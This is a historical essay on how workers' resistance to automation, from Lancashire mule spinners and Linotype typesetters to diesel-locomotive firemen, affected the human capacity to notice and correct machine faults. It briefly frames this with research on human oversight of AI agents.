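# Worker resistance to automation and the human ability to oversee machines

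## What a person needs in order to oversee a machine

When a machine takes over a skilled job, the employer often keeps someone to watch it. Most of the time this person has little to do, but eventually the machine makes a mistake, and the person has to notice and correct it, or at least stop the machine before the damage spreads. Workers have fought over such machines since the first textile factories. Resistance to automation is any collective effort by workers to stop, delay or change it, including machine-breaking, strikes, contract clauses and lobbying. The newest disputes concern AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Historians and economists have mostly studied how resistance affected jobs, wages and growth, and less often whether it left people who could correct the machine.

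Oversight capacity is the ability of people at work to notice that a machine is going wrong and to correct or stop it in time. It requires a person who is present and has skill, information, authority to intervene, and time to do so.

To oversee a machine, a person must be present, be able to recognise a fault, have access to accurate information about what the machine is doing, have the authority to stop it, and have enough time to judge its output. The lack of any one of these can let a fault go uncorrected. Suppose a temperature sensor fails in an industrial bakery's conveyor oven, and the loaves come out brown outside and raw in the middle. If the manager has sent the attendant to load lorries, nobody sees the loaves. An attendant who has never baked may see them and think they are good. A trained baker could tell from the weight of one loaf, but not if the loaves travel to the wrapping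 machine behind steel covers and the control panel displays the chosen temperature instead of the actual one. Even a baker who notices the fault can't stop the oven if only a supervisor may press the stop button and the supervisor has gone home. A baker who is allowed to press it will still let raw bread through if they have to judge a hundred loaves a minute.

Research on AI oversight has produced similar lists of requirements. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring works only if signs of trouble are available and overseers detect them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, overseers need authority, skill, willingness, and an action that is still feasible given the time, effort and cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a shorter list for reviewers: usable evidence, time to assess it,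 authority, and a means of changing the outcome. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal". An employer who keeps the reviewer but drops these conditions creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four requirements: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, is in control of his or her own actions, and wants to do the job properly. Their discussion of factory robots shows how easily an overseer can have the power to act in appearance only. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is any override (a human action that changes or stops what an automatic machine is doing) in a workplace that routinely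 ignores overrides. They leave competence out of their definition because they see a competent person as one who is likely to meet the other requirements. In labour disputes, competence should be considered separately, because workers and employers were often fighting over skill.

Both groups of researchers also treat willingness as necessary, though it is not among the five conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats it as a matter of job design, because satisfying work makes overseers more likely to intend to do the job well. But in a work-to-rule, a protest in which workers follow their instructions exactly and withhold their own judgement, all five conditions may hold and the machine may still go uncorrected. Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, and a level that is enough in one setting may be useless in another.

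### Four results of resistance

A dispute over a machine can leave these conditions in very different states. Four results matter most:

- The workers keep their working skill. They go on doing or directing enough of the task to recognise a fault and deal with it.
- The workers keep a post without the skill. A contract or a law holds someone beside the machine after the real work has gone. Critics call this featherbedding, meaning that workers stay in posts which no longer have enough work to justify them.
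- The employer removes the workers sooner than it otherwise would have, because the dispute has made them look costly or unreliable next to a machine.
- The employer, or a rival group of workers, shuts the union's members out of the new control work. Oversight capacity may survive, but it now belongs to programmers or technicians, who may not work anywhere near the machine.

Deskilling, the loss of skill from a job, can accompany any of them. It happens when an employer redesigns the work to need less skill, or when a worker who keeps the job stops practising the skills it used to require.

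One dispute can produce more than one of these results. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) traces the history of Local No. 6 of the International Typographical Union, whose members set the type for New York's newspapers. After 1948 the local faced punched tape that drove automatic typecasting machines, and then photographic methods that replaced metal type. In 1955 the publishers recognised the local's right to the new work. A 1961 agreement required any newspaper that wanted tape to train twice as many operators as it needed, in a 70-week course. The newspaper also had to have union journeymen monitor the automatic machines, with no more than three machines per journeyman. In 1965 the union won a veto over further automation.

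The 1961 rules look generous as a design for oversight, because trained people stood at the machines and had few enough of them to watch. Parker reads the rules chiefly as a way to make the equipment too expensive, and by 1962 only papers that printed editions outside the city had found tape worth the money. The arrangement broke down in 1974. The *Daily News* had phototypesetting machines run by staff from outside the union, and it used them to set the paper during a slowdown. The local struck, but the other unions did not respect its picket line, and after 16 days it settled. It let the publishers automate freely in return for better pensions, early-retirement bonuses and lifetime job guarantees. With no new jobs, the local gained no new members and shrank. Parker studied why the union fought and did not measure how many faults its journeymen caught, so the value of their monitoring remains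 unknown.

### Positions on machines, skill and unions

Much of the debate about machines and skill goes back to *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, in which Harry Braverman (1974), a coppersmith turned publisher, argued that managers use machines to take skill and control away from workers. Employers buy workers' time rather than a fixed amount of work, so they have a constant reason to take over the direction of the work, and machines let them do so. Braverman thought the important thing about a machine was what guides it, not its speed or size. A power drill is guided by hand, a lathe with a fixed tool path partly guides itself, and some machines take instructions from outside, which can come from an office. In his account, the technology does not require control to sit in an office. Owners put it there because this makes labour cheaper and easier to manage, which gives machinery under capitalism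 the function of "divesting the mass of workers of their control over their own labor". His main example was numerical control, in which machine tools run from coded instructions.

Braverman relied heavily on James Bright of the Harvard Business School, who in the 1950s studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems and ranked machinery on seventeen levels of mechanisation. The skill operators needed rose over the first four levels, while they still controlled the tool, and fell after that. On the top levels the operator became "a sort of watchman". Repair skills became concentrated among a few workers. One plant with 700 maintenance workers needed only three or four competent electronic repairmen on each shift. Bright wrote from management's point of view, so his finding is hard to dismiss as partisan.

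Bright's watchman has nothing to contribute while the machine functions normally, but the ability to oversee it matters when it does not. A job may demand almost no skill for months and then a great deal for ten minutes, and a curve of average requirements will not show those ten minutes. Responsibility and education were the only worker contributions that did not clearly shrink towards nothing at the highest levels. A watchman who keeps the responsibility but loses the rest is in the position that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

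Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) argues that many readers have reduced Braverman's thesis to the claim that work becomes steadily simpler, which Braverman himself considered too simple. Other objections have more force. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, observed that the findings depended on the type of study. Studies of the whole economy suggested little net change in skill, while case studies showed sharp rises and falls within particular sectors. Both can be right, since gains in one trade may offset losses in another, but an economy-wide average doesn't show what happened to the skills of workers at a particular machine. Critics also charge that Braverman neglected workers' own struggles. This gap is more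 serious for the study of resistance, because an account in which managers prevail explains little about the disputes in which they had to give way.

Economists and historians of technology have worried more about the harm done by blocking machines. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, treats resistance as a central reason why some societies fell behind. When a new technique threatens people's skills or equipment, they have a strong motive to organise, while the consumers who gain from it are many and scattered. The textile industry declined in the west of England, where opposition to its machinery was well organised. Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) highlights his emphasis on a society that is open to new ideas and allows change. In a more recent case, a VoxEU column citing work by Schmitz describes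 how productivity in American iron-ore mining rose sharply after competition from Brazil led the unions to concede changes in work practices.

Mokyr calls it unwarranted to blame organised labour alone, since employers may also prefer a quiet life, and he accepts that most innovations are duds. He says the historian's task is to separate resistance that spared the economy a costly dud from resistance that held back progress. Productivity figures are a poor tool for that when the benefit is oversight. A worker who only watches the machine adds hours but no output, so dismissing him improves the figures even if he would have caught the next serious fault.

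Other scholars hold that the form of a union shapes how it responds to automation. Parker argues that the members of a craft union all do the same kind of work and face the same threat, so they fight automation. An industrial union also includes members who stand to gain from a more profitable employer, so its leaders accept automation and try to protect the members it harms. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, did this in the 1950s and 1960s, when it asked for retraining, severance pay and early retirement. Most of those measures protected people's incomes but did not settle who would be able to stop the machine. Parker concedes that craft unions also tend to be smaller and more skilled, and that either trait might explain the difference. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, are persuaded by Nuvolari's argument that even the machine-breakers of the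 Industrial Revolution mainly wanted to steer employers away from deskilling machines, rather than to stop invention altogether.

### The missing comparison

Knowing how a dispute affected oversight capacity would require seeing the same workplace without the dispute, which history almost never allows. The nearest substitute is a similar workplace with the same machine and no dispute, but that comparison can mislead. Mokyr observes that people resist harder the more specific and valuable the skill they stand to lose. Disputes should therefore cluster where workers are already unusually skilled, so if skilled people are still at their machines after a strike, the strike may not be the reason. Conversely, if employers automate fastest where they expect trouble, an observer may blame the union for worker removals that would have happened anyway.

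The surviving records also favour long fights with dramatic endings. Parker could follow the New York typographers closely because the newspapers covered them thoroughly, and the newspapers did so because these unions could shut them down. The strike that began in December 1962 stopped every daily in the city for 114 days. When a foreman quietly agrees that an operator may stop the line whenever she dislikes its sound, they leave no such record, so the modest arrangements that may have done most for oversight are the most likely to have been lost.

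Schneider and Vipond report that economic historians have taken little interest in the content of jobs, that labour historians have rarely compared cases systematically, and that the effect of resistance on the direction of technology has received less attention than the resistance itself. Studies seldom measure safety and skill together, which is an obstacle because neither can be inferred from the other. A low accident rate may reflect alert operators or merely a reliable machine, and a skilled operator may not be allowed to touch the controls.

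Good evidence would compare workplaces that installed the same machine at about the same time, some with a union clause about staffing or control and some without, or one workplace before and after such a clause took effect. It would cover all five conditions, not just the job title. It would also record which faults people caught, which they missed, and how long they took. Logs of overrides are valuable for this, since an accident that an operator prevents may leave no other trace. Planting faults in a simulator, or on a line where they can do no harm, is better still. Sterz and colleagues note that practice with deliberate errors can also help people recognise real ones later. The test would need to be repeated some years later, when the workers who learned the job by hand have begun to retire. Few past disputes left records nearly this complete. Contracts and staffing figures are much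 more common, but they show at most who was present and what the rules allowed them to do.

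## Spinners, typesetters and glass blowers, 1811–1926

The best-known machine-breakers objected to particular machines and particular ways of using them. The Luddites were English textile workers who began smashing knitting frames near Nottingham in March 1811. Framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-driven frames, attacked employers who used wide frames and untrained labour to make cheap, poor goods. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked frames that needed less skill to do the same job. They often sent the owner a letter of demands first. Lancashire crowds had made a similar distinction in 1779. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, records that they wrecked spinning jennies with more than 20 spindles, or cut them down to that size, because a family could use a 20-spindle jenny at home. By about 1816 the authorities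 had ended the Luddite movement with some 12,000 troops, a law of 1812 that made frame-breaking a capital crime, and a number of hangings. The croppers' trade disappeared, and the defeat left no agreement about who would run the shearing frames or what training they should have.

### The self-acting mule

Cotton spinners fought their employers for much longer, and their case is more informative about skill. The spinning mule, which Samuel Crompton developed in the 1770s, draws loose ropes of cotton into yarn. Its spindles stand on a carriage that rolls out about five feet, stretching and twisting the cotton, and then rolls back while the spindles wind the finished yarn. By the 1820s power drove the carriage out and one man could tend a pair of mules, but the winding still depended on his hands. According to Chapman, the spinner used one hand to guide the faller, a wire that set where the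 yarn landed on the spindle, and the other to turn a screw that varied the spindles' speed.

Mules grew longer and carried more spindles, and employers wanted to pay less for each pound of yarn spun on the long ones, but the spinners demanded the old rates. They struck at Hyde in 1824, Manchester in 1829, Ashton in 1830 and Glasgow in 1837, and lost every time. In Manchester strike pay fell to 2s. 3d. a week. After six months the men voted by a majority of three to hold out, but their leaders, who wanted to end the strike, announced the opposite result. Some employers sided with the spinners because they owned short mules and feared that rivals with long ones would undersell them. In 1831 a group of these employers formed a joint committee with the men.

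Other Manchester employers wanted a mule that could wind yarn without a skilled man, and they asked Richard Roberts, a Welsh-born toolmaker, to build one. According to Bailey (1879), in *Richard Roberts, the Inventor*, the spinners had stopped the mills and left weavers and dyers idle without yarn. Roberts at first refused, then had a hand mule set up in his works so that he could study its motions. According to an account on Grace's Guide, a website on British industrial history, the employers called on him three times during the strike. Bailey says Roberts was reluctant because he was busy with locomotives, while the Grace's Guide account says he pleaded ignorance of cotton spinning. Both accounts date from decades after the event, but they agree that the strikes led to the order.

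Roberts took out his first patent in 1825, but that machine failed. He patented an improved version in 1830. According to Grace's Guide, it cost £12,000 to develop, and by 1839 his firm had recovered only £7,000 of that. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist and champion of the factory system, celebrated the self-acting mule in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) as proof that capital could use science to make unruly workers docile. In the extract published by Fordham University, he says the machine's effect is to discharge most of the male spinners.

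Yet men were still running Lancashire's mules at the end of the century. Chapman found that the self-actor spread slowly, although Bailey, an admirer of Roberts, wrote that employers adopted it immediately and counted more than sixty mills using it by 1834. The machine was expensive, many owners doubted that it worked, and for many years its winding was defective. It took over coarse and medium yarns between about 1850 and 1860. Fine spinning changed more slowly: Bolton still had 516 pairs of hand mules in 1882, down from 1,300 five years earlier. Employers often said that the spinners' strikes had forced the machine into use. That may have been true in some places, but in most of the industry the strikes sped up the attempt to replace the spinners much more than the replacement itself.

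### What the minder still did

Winding was difficult because a mule winds each thread into a cop, a small cylinder of yarn with conical ends. As the carriage rolls in, it releases a fixed length of yarn for every inch it travels, and the spindles have to take up exactly that much. Each turn takes up more yarn where the cop is wide than where it is narrow. If a cop is 3 centimetres across at its widest point and 0.8 at its nose, a metre of yarn needs about 11 turns at the wide part and about 40 at the nose, so the spindles must speed up each time the carriage rolls in. If they turn too slowly, the yarn goes slack and curls into snarls, and if they turn too fast, it breaks.

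Roberts's answer was the quadrant, an arm that swings through about a quarter of a circle. In the patent *Improvement in self-acting mules for spinning* (1871), the Oldham inventor Dodd calls it the arrangement most commonly in use. A chain runs from the arm to a drum on the carriage, and the drum drives the spindles. When the carriage rolls in, it moves away from the arm, so the chain unwinds and turns the drum. The arm swings after the carriage. At first its end follows closely, so little chain unwinds and the spindles turn slowly. As the arm tips over, its end moves mostly downwards, so more chain unwinds for each inch the carriage travels, and the spindles speed up just as the yarn reaches the narrow nose.

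This works well once the cop has its full shape, but a new cop starts as a bare spindle, which is narrow along its whole length. The chain is therefore fastened to a nut on a screw that runs along the arm. At the start of a new set of cops, the nut sits near the pivot, where it hardly moves, so the spindles turn fast throughout the run. As the base of the cop thickens, the nut has to move gradually outwards along the screw until the base reaches its full width.

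On the ordinary self-actor, the minder, the man in charge of a pair of mules, moved the quadrant nut by hand. He used the tension of the yarn to judge how far to turn the screw. A single quadrant drove every spindle on the carriage, so a badly placed nut could spoil the yarn on the whole row. By the late nineteenth century, a carriage could hold more than 1,300 spindles.

Inventors kept trying to automate this job as well. Roberts patented further changes in 1847, and Bailey credits one of them with almost eliminating snarls, which implies that they had been common on earlier machines. Metcalf and Gibbons (1873), in *Improvement in self-acting spinning-mules*, patented a rod that turned the screw whenever the yarn became too tight. In the mule described in Google Patents' *Spinning-mule*, the machine adjusted the quadrant while the base of the cop was forming, but someone still had to run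 the nut down by hand before the next set. Patents show that inventors still thought the regulation of winding worth automating forty years after Roberts's improved machine, though they don't show how many mills bought these devices.

Chapman wrote that when the self-actor was in order, the spinner had only to supervise it and piece (join broken threads). When it was out of order, he suddenly needed skill, as Bright's watchman did. Chapman also expected automatic machinery to need better workers in the end, because it is complicated, delicate and expensive, and the people who manage it must understand it to get the best results. He admitted that industry was still far from this ideal. His view is nearly the reverse of Braverman's later thesis that managers use machines to take skill away from workers.

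### Why employers kept the minders

Historians disagree about why Ure's prediction failed. Tertzakian (2024), in *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labour in Mule Spinning*, lists the main explanations: male unions kept women out, men were more effective supervisors, or changing the settled way of organising the work would have cost too much.

William Lazonick, in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), argued that minders kept their position because of labour relations. The self-actor had removed much of the craft, he argued, and employers could in principle have put cheaper workers on it. But the minder also recruited, paid and drove his piecers, the young assistants who joined the threads. This saved Lancashire's many small, fiercely competing firms the cost of supervising them. Later the union grew strong enough to protect the minder's position through district wage lists.

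In *Technological change and the 'self-acting' mule* (1986), Mary Freifeld put more weight on skill. She argued that the mule was never fully self-acting, since the minder still regulated the winding and kept the machine in tune. Women couldn't simply replace him, because men had taken over mule spinning long before and passed the knowledge on to other men.

Tertzakian's evidence fits the timing in Freifeld's argument. It comes from the accounts of Samuel Oldknow, an early maker of fine muslin, and includes 845 observations of spinners who worked for him outside the factory between 1788 and 1792. Men and women often earned the same rate for the same yarn, but men came to dominate the finest and best-paid yarns, which were spun on large mules that took strength to drive by hand. Men therefore dominated the best-paid spinning some forty years before Roberts had a practical self-actor, though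 the accounts can't show how much skill a self-actor needed in 1850.

Glasgow is better evidence for Lazonick. After the spinners lost their strike there in 1837, some mills put women on self-actors under male overseers. The machine evidently didn't need a man of the minder's standing at every pair. It may still have needed somebody nearby who understood it, and in these mills that person was the overseer. The two explanations are compatible if they answer different questions. The unfinished automation explains why a mill had to keep someone who understood the machine close to it, while labour relations help to explain why Lancashire had one such man for every pair of mules instead of one overseer for many.

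The Lancashire arrangement was good for oversight. The minder stood beside the carriage, could see and feel the tension of the yarn, knew what it meant, and could adjust or stop the mule. The carriage made several trips a minute, so he saw the effect of a correction almost at once. He also lost money on bad yarn, because mills paid him by output. Employers kept him in this position largely for their own reasons, not because of the great strikes, which the spinners lost. The union defended the post afterwards.

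### The Linotype

American typesetters had a stronger union and a clearer plan when their machine arrived. Hand compositors picked metal letters out of a case one by one. Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in 1886, replaced this with a keyboard. Each key released a small brass mould. The machine assembled the moulds into a line, spread the words to fill the column, and cast the whole line in hot metal. A good operator could set several times as much type as a hand compositor.

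George Barnett, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, studied the change in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926). From the late 1880s the International Typographical Union, the parent body of New York's Local No. 6, accepted the Linotype on condition that trained printers ran it, at wages that the local unions would negotiate. The locals usually wanted pay by time instead of by the amount set, and a shorter working day. Compositors who already had jobs got a chance to learn the keyboard. Apprentices still had to learn the whole trade, not just how to run the machine.

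Employers could have hired typists, who were cheaper and already knew how to use a keyboard. But a Linotype operator also had to read untidy copy, correct spelling and punctuation, decide where to divide a word, and judge whether a line was full enough to cast. If the line was too loose, molten metal could squirt between the moulds. Compositors could already do most of this, though they had to learn the keyboard, so an employer who accepted the union's terms gave up fairly little. Cheap typesetting also encouraged newspapers to print more pages, which made work for many of the men the machine would otherwise have displaced.

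The union's early Linotype policy did more for oversight than a rule that merely kept a printer in the room, because the operator did the work, saw the copy and the line together, and could correct a mistake before the metal was cast. The union later enforced rules that made its members set type nobody needed, but this policy gave them a real job on the machine. Barnett was interested in jobs, wages and skill, and did not count the errors that trained printers caught and typists would have missed.

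### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

Barnett's other trades fared worse. The stone planer, which spread through American stone yards from the 1890s, cut flat surfaces and mouldings in soft stone such as limestone. Many local branches of the stonecutters' union tried to ban it, limit its use, or refuse planer-cut stone from other towns. These rules were hard to sustain because a city that kept planers out lost work to places that allowed them. The union later claimed the work of running the machines for its own members, but by then people from outside the trade were operating many of them, and the job took only a small part of what a stonecutter knew.

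Bottle blowers faced two kinds of machine. With the semi-automatic kind, a worker still gathered molten glass from the furnace and fed it into the machine, and compressed air did the blowing. The machine Michael Owens developed in the first years of the twentieth century sucked up the glass itself and produced finished bottles, so it needed neither a gatherer nor a blower. The Glass Bottle Blowers' Association accepted wage cuts to help hand production compete, and it tried to get its members the work of running the semi-automatic machines. The wage cuts helped blowers keep working for a while, but by the mid-1920s machines made nearly all ordinary bottles.

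The glass trade gives reason to doubt that the printers succeeded because they chose a wiser policy. One glass union faced two machines, and what it could save depended heavily on the machine. Claiming the job of operating the Owens machine could not have preserved much of the blower's craft, since the process no longer used almost anything he had done with his breath and hands. The new job required mechanical knowledge, and a machinist had more of that than a blower.

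Unions also chose policies to suit the machines they faced. Printers could welcome the Linotype because they were the best people to run it, while stonecutters had much less to gain from welcoming the planer. Simply comparing the unions therefore overstates the effect of policy, because the technology explains some of the difference. Policy still mattered where a machine could be staffed in more than one way. Publishers might have trained typists and accepted more errors, just as some Glasgow mills ran self-actors without a minder at each pair. The stonecutters might have kept more of the planer work if they had claimed it from the start, although it would have used little of their skill.

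Barnett's cases don't show how much policy mattered, because all his trades already had established unions when the machines arrived. The printers were also lucky that their market was growing. If newspapers had stayed the same size, the union would have had to divide a shrinking amount of work among its members, and its agreement might have looked much less successful.

### Deskilling across American factories

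These trades were unusual in having powerful unions. The best evidence for the wider trend is a survey that the United States Department of Labor published in 1899. Its agents recorded each step in making hundreds of precisely defined products, such as a hundred pairs of a particular kind of men's shoe, first by old hand methods and then in a modern factory. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) quote Ure's prediction that "mere overlookers of machines" would eventually replace skilled workers, then test it against the survey.

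Atack and two colleagues matched 4,398 operations across hand and factory production and used job titles to sort the workers by skill. They counted an operation as deskilled if less-skilled workers did a larger share of it in the factory than under the hand method. By this measure, they found deskilling in about 36% of operations. Skilled workers' average share of working time fell from 44% to 13%.

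Powered machinery explained surprisingly little of this deskilling. Factory owners chose which operations to mechanise, so simply comparing mechanised and unmechanised work could mislead. An expert in the history of technology on the research team therefore looked only at a list of words describing tasks under the hand method, such as "cutting", "sewing" and "marking", and judged which activities could have been mechanised by the end of the nineteenth century. Technical feasibility did not depend on an owner's preferences, so it helped to isolate the effect of the machine. Mechanising an operation raised the chance of deskilling by about 10 percentage points. Since 55% of the factory operations used power, mechanisation accounted for about 16% of the deskilling.

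The division of labour was much more strongly associated with deskilling. An average worker performed 49% of the operations that went into a product under hand methods, but only 9% in the factory. Atack and colleagues attribute about 45% of the deskilling to this change, though they do not claim to have proved that it was the cause. When they control for it, the scale of production and several other differences, the estimated effect of mechanisation shrinks and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Even in operations without any powered machine, skilled workers' share of the time fell from 42% to about 18%.

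A job title is a rough guide to what a person can do. The survey also deliberately compared the most modern factories with the most old-fashioned hand work, so it probably overstates the deskilling in manufacturing as a whole. The comparison leaves out operations that had no counterpart in hand production, including any new tasks of setting up or watching a machine. "Overseeing" appears 169 times among the hand operations, though, and the expert classed it with the activities that nineteenth-century machinery could not take over.

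Dividing up a job can weaken workers' ability to oversee it, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the machines. A shoemaker who has made the whole shoe can tell that a split seam began with badly cut leather. A worker who only stitches may see the split but not know its cause, even if her machine is simple and she is allowed to stop it whenever she likes. A union can win its members the right to operate a machine, and they can still lose this wider knowledge if the employer divides up the rest of the job. The printers had some protection because their apprentices had to learn the whole trade before they could make a living at the keyboard.

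## Firemen on diesel locomotives and operators in automatic lifts, 1937–1972

The fireman on an American steam locomotive was learning the job of the engineer, as Americans call the driver, and hoped to become one. He worked on the left side of the cab, across from the engineer, and his first duty was to keep the fire fuelled. According to Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949), he also called out signals, watched the track, looked back along the train on curves, and was close enough to stop it in an emergency. Presidents appointed such boards to investigate railroad disputes that threatened to become strikes. Shovelling coal by hand left a fireman limited time to watch, but mechanical stokers and oil burners reduced firing mainly to working valves, so he could look out much more.

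A diesel had no fire, but somebody had to patrol the engine room behind the cab. In 1949 the firemen's union estimated that this took about 30% of running time, while the railroads thought it took much less. The board found the work simple, and alarms in the cab warned of most faults. The location of the work caused more trouble than its difficulty, because the fireman had to leave the engineer alone to check the machinery. On a steam engine he had done nearly everything beside the engineer.

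### The agreement of 1937

Railroads began running diesels on main lines in about 1935, and some saw no need for a fireman. Time magazine reported that the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy put a single engineer on each of its streamlined Zephyrs. The railroad also fitted a dead man's control, which stops the train if the engineer lets go of the throttle. Some companies sent mechanics along to look after the engines because they thought firemen lacked the training. They may have been right, since Emergency Board No. 70 heard evidence that the mechanics had to do most of the engine-room work at first.

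The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen fought to keep its members on diesel locomotives, and in February 1937 the railroads signed the National Diesel Agreement. It required a fireman on main-line passenger diesels and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels. The agreement created only about 230 jobs immediately. The union's president told local leaders that the jobs on future locomotives mattered more, and he was right, as the major railroads went from 1,713 diesel units in 1943 to 8,890 by April 1949.

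A locomotive's weight is a rough guide to how much there is to oversee, and the weight limit also caused disputes. According to Emergency Board No. 61, the union held a strike ballot on the Pennsylvania Railroad in late 1947, partly over three 88,000-pound yard diesels that ran without firemen.

Under agreements of 1943 and 1944, the fireman on a fast passenger train with several diesel units had to stay in the cab while the train was moving. If the machinery needed attention, the crew was supposed to stop the train. The union complained that firemen often broke this rule to keep to the timetable. In 1947 it demanded a second fireman on main-line diesels, so that one could always stay in the cab. The railroads estimated the cost at more than $40 million a year.

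### The commission and the arbitrators

In November 1959 the railroads gave notice that they wanted to remove firemen from freight trains and from yard engines, which move wagons around in sidings. A Presidential Railroad Commission, with five members from each side and five from outside the industry, then studied the dispute for over a year and held 96 days of hearings. Its February 1962 report recommended gradually removing more than 40,000 freight and yard firemen, according to Time's *Railroads*, but accepted that fast passenger trains still needed firemen. The unions rejected most of the commission's proposals.

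The railroads and the unions were closer than their public quarrel suggested. According to Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963), the railroads agreed that most of the fireman's work on freight diesels was necessary, but argued that other crew members could do it. The unions had implied that some daytime yard jobs and branch-line jobs could go. The board suggested that a railroad could leave a fireman's post unfilled when it became vacant, unless a union showed that this would endanger safety or overburden the rest of the crew. It wanted the parties to test the question on particular jobs, because safety and hardship were "merely words except as they take on meaning in actual situations".

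Negotiations failed again, and in August 1963 Congress banned a strike and sent the question to arbitration. It had never before imposed arbitration by law to prevent a national rail strike, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970). Arbitration Board No. 282 had two railroad members, two union members and three neutrals. The neutrals wrote its award that November, and the union members dissented. According to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964), each railroad listed the freight and yard crews that it thought could do without a fireman, and the union could keep firemen on up to 10% of the crews on each list. The railroad could then remove the remaining firemen's posts, subject to severance pay and other protection for the men.

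### Lookout, relief and repairs

Much of the safety argument was about whether trains needed a second lookout. The unions argued that faster trains and heavier road traffic at crossings made a trained observer on the left side of the cab more necessary. The railroads replied that a brakeman already rode at the front of most freight trains, and that the view from a diesel was much better than from a steam engine. In 1949 the firemen's union had objected that the brakeman had other duties and lacked a fireman's training. The arbitrators found that the great majority of freight and yard crews did not need a fireman as lookout. The railroads agreed to keep firemen on passenger trains because nobody else rode in the cab with the engineer.

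Firemen could also take over if the engineer collapsed. The commission and the arbitrators both thought the dead man's control could replace them in this role on yard engines, but that a yard engine had to have a working control before it could run without a fireman. The D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) quotes both on this point. Emergency Board No. 70 had earlier doubted that the device was wholly reliable. Even a perfect one only stops a train whose engineer has let go. An engineer who is awake but has misread a signal keeps his hand on the control, and only another person, or a separate system that checks the signals, can correct him.

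The case for keeping firemen to do mechanical checks was weaker. Manufacturers had moved some controls into the cab and made others automatic, and better maintenance at terminals left less to do on the road. The arbitrators concluded that firemen were unnecessary for certain mechanical duties, but they rejected the charge that freight and yard firemen did no useful work, calling it "frequently and irresponsibly made".

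That finding makes it hard to call the whole job featherbedding. Firemen had a good view and could stop the train, and many knew enough to recognise an engineer's mistake. The arbitrators decided that most crews could manage without this extra protection. But they admitted that safety is "essentially a relative concept", so their award was partly a judgement about how much protection was worth paying for.

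### What happened to accidents

By 1970 the railroads had removed 18,000 firemen's jobs, and about 20,000 firemen remained, including those on passenger trains. The railroads dismissed far fewer than 18,000 firemen. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would lose their jobs outright, while most would stay until they retired, died, left, or received an offer of comparable work. The railroads told Emergency Board No. 177 that they had saved more than a billion dollars in six years.

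The courts considered how the crew cuts affected safety because Arkansas still required six-man crews on longer freight trains and many yard engines. In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), the judges of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas noted that railroad accidents had increased nationally in 1964, 1965 and 1966, as crews shrank, while casualties had fallen. Both trends had begun before the award. The judges concluded that the cuts had made no substantial difference to safety and struck down the Arkansas laws.

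The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968, calling the evidence conflicting and largely inconclusive. Many railroad employees had described incidents in which a fireman or another extra crew member had helped prevent a serious accident. The court left it to legislators to decide how much to pay for such protection. In 1970 the union tried again with statistical charts that linked higher accident rates to the loss of firemen. The railroads disputed this evidence, and Emergency Board No. 177 did not find it compelling.

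These figures cannot settle whether firemen prevented accidents, because national totals combine accidents a fireman might have prevented with those caused by broken rails and faulty wagons, which he could do little about. Comparing crews that kept a fireman with crews that lost one would also mislead. The union could choose the protected 10% on safety grounds, so those crews may have had the most dangerous work. They could have had more accidents than the others even if their firemen prevented many.

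Arkansas offered a better comparison because the same railroads used six-man crews inside the state and smaller crews in the states around it, but neither court's opinion gives accident rates on either side of the border. The trial court relied partly on Arkansas's short railroads, which the laws exempted and which seemed to operate safely with two to six men. The Supreme Court pointed out that at least one of them had a top speed of 35 miles an hour, compared with 65 or 75 on the longer lines.

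The figures from before the removals have a similar weakness. Emergency Board No. 70 examined 96 collisions, derailments and crossing accidents involving diesels and found that the fireman had been in the cab in 77 of them, or 80%. This suggests that the existing rules usually kept two men in front, which was the board's point, but it does not show whether the second man helped. The share would be about 80% if firemen spent 80% of running time in the cab and made no difference, and 82% if they spent 90% of the time there and halved the risk. The board acknowledged that firemen had probably helped to avert other accidents that left no record.

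The National Railway Labor Conference's *Standard Daily and Mileage Rates of Pay* (2020) still listed an extra $6 per basic day for an engineer working without a fireman where the old diesel agreement would have required one. The payment did not provide a second crew member, and whether trains need one is again an issue in today's disputes over train crews.

### The left-hand seat as a school

Both sides gave far more attention to lookouts and costs than to where the next engineers would come from. A fireman rode beside an experienced engineer for years, watching how the engineer braked a heavy train on a wet hill and what he did when a signal looked wrong. The fireman then moved up by seniority towards the engineer's job. This training was almost a by-product of a post that existed for other reasons, so it was easy for the railroads to overlook when they cut the post.

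On many southern railroads, agreements between the companies and the brotherhood, which admitted only white members, barred Black firemen from becoming engineers. Some of the most experienced firemen therefore could never use what they had learned on the job as engineers. In 1949 the labour leader A. Philip Randolph and a colleague asked Emergency Board No. 70 to let a committee organising Black firemen take part in its proceedings, but the board refused.

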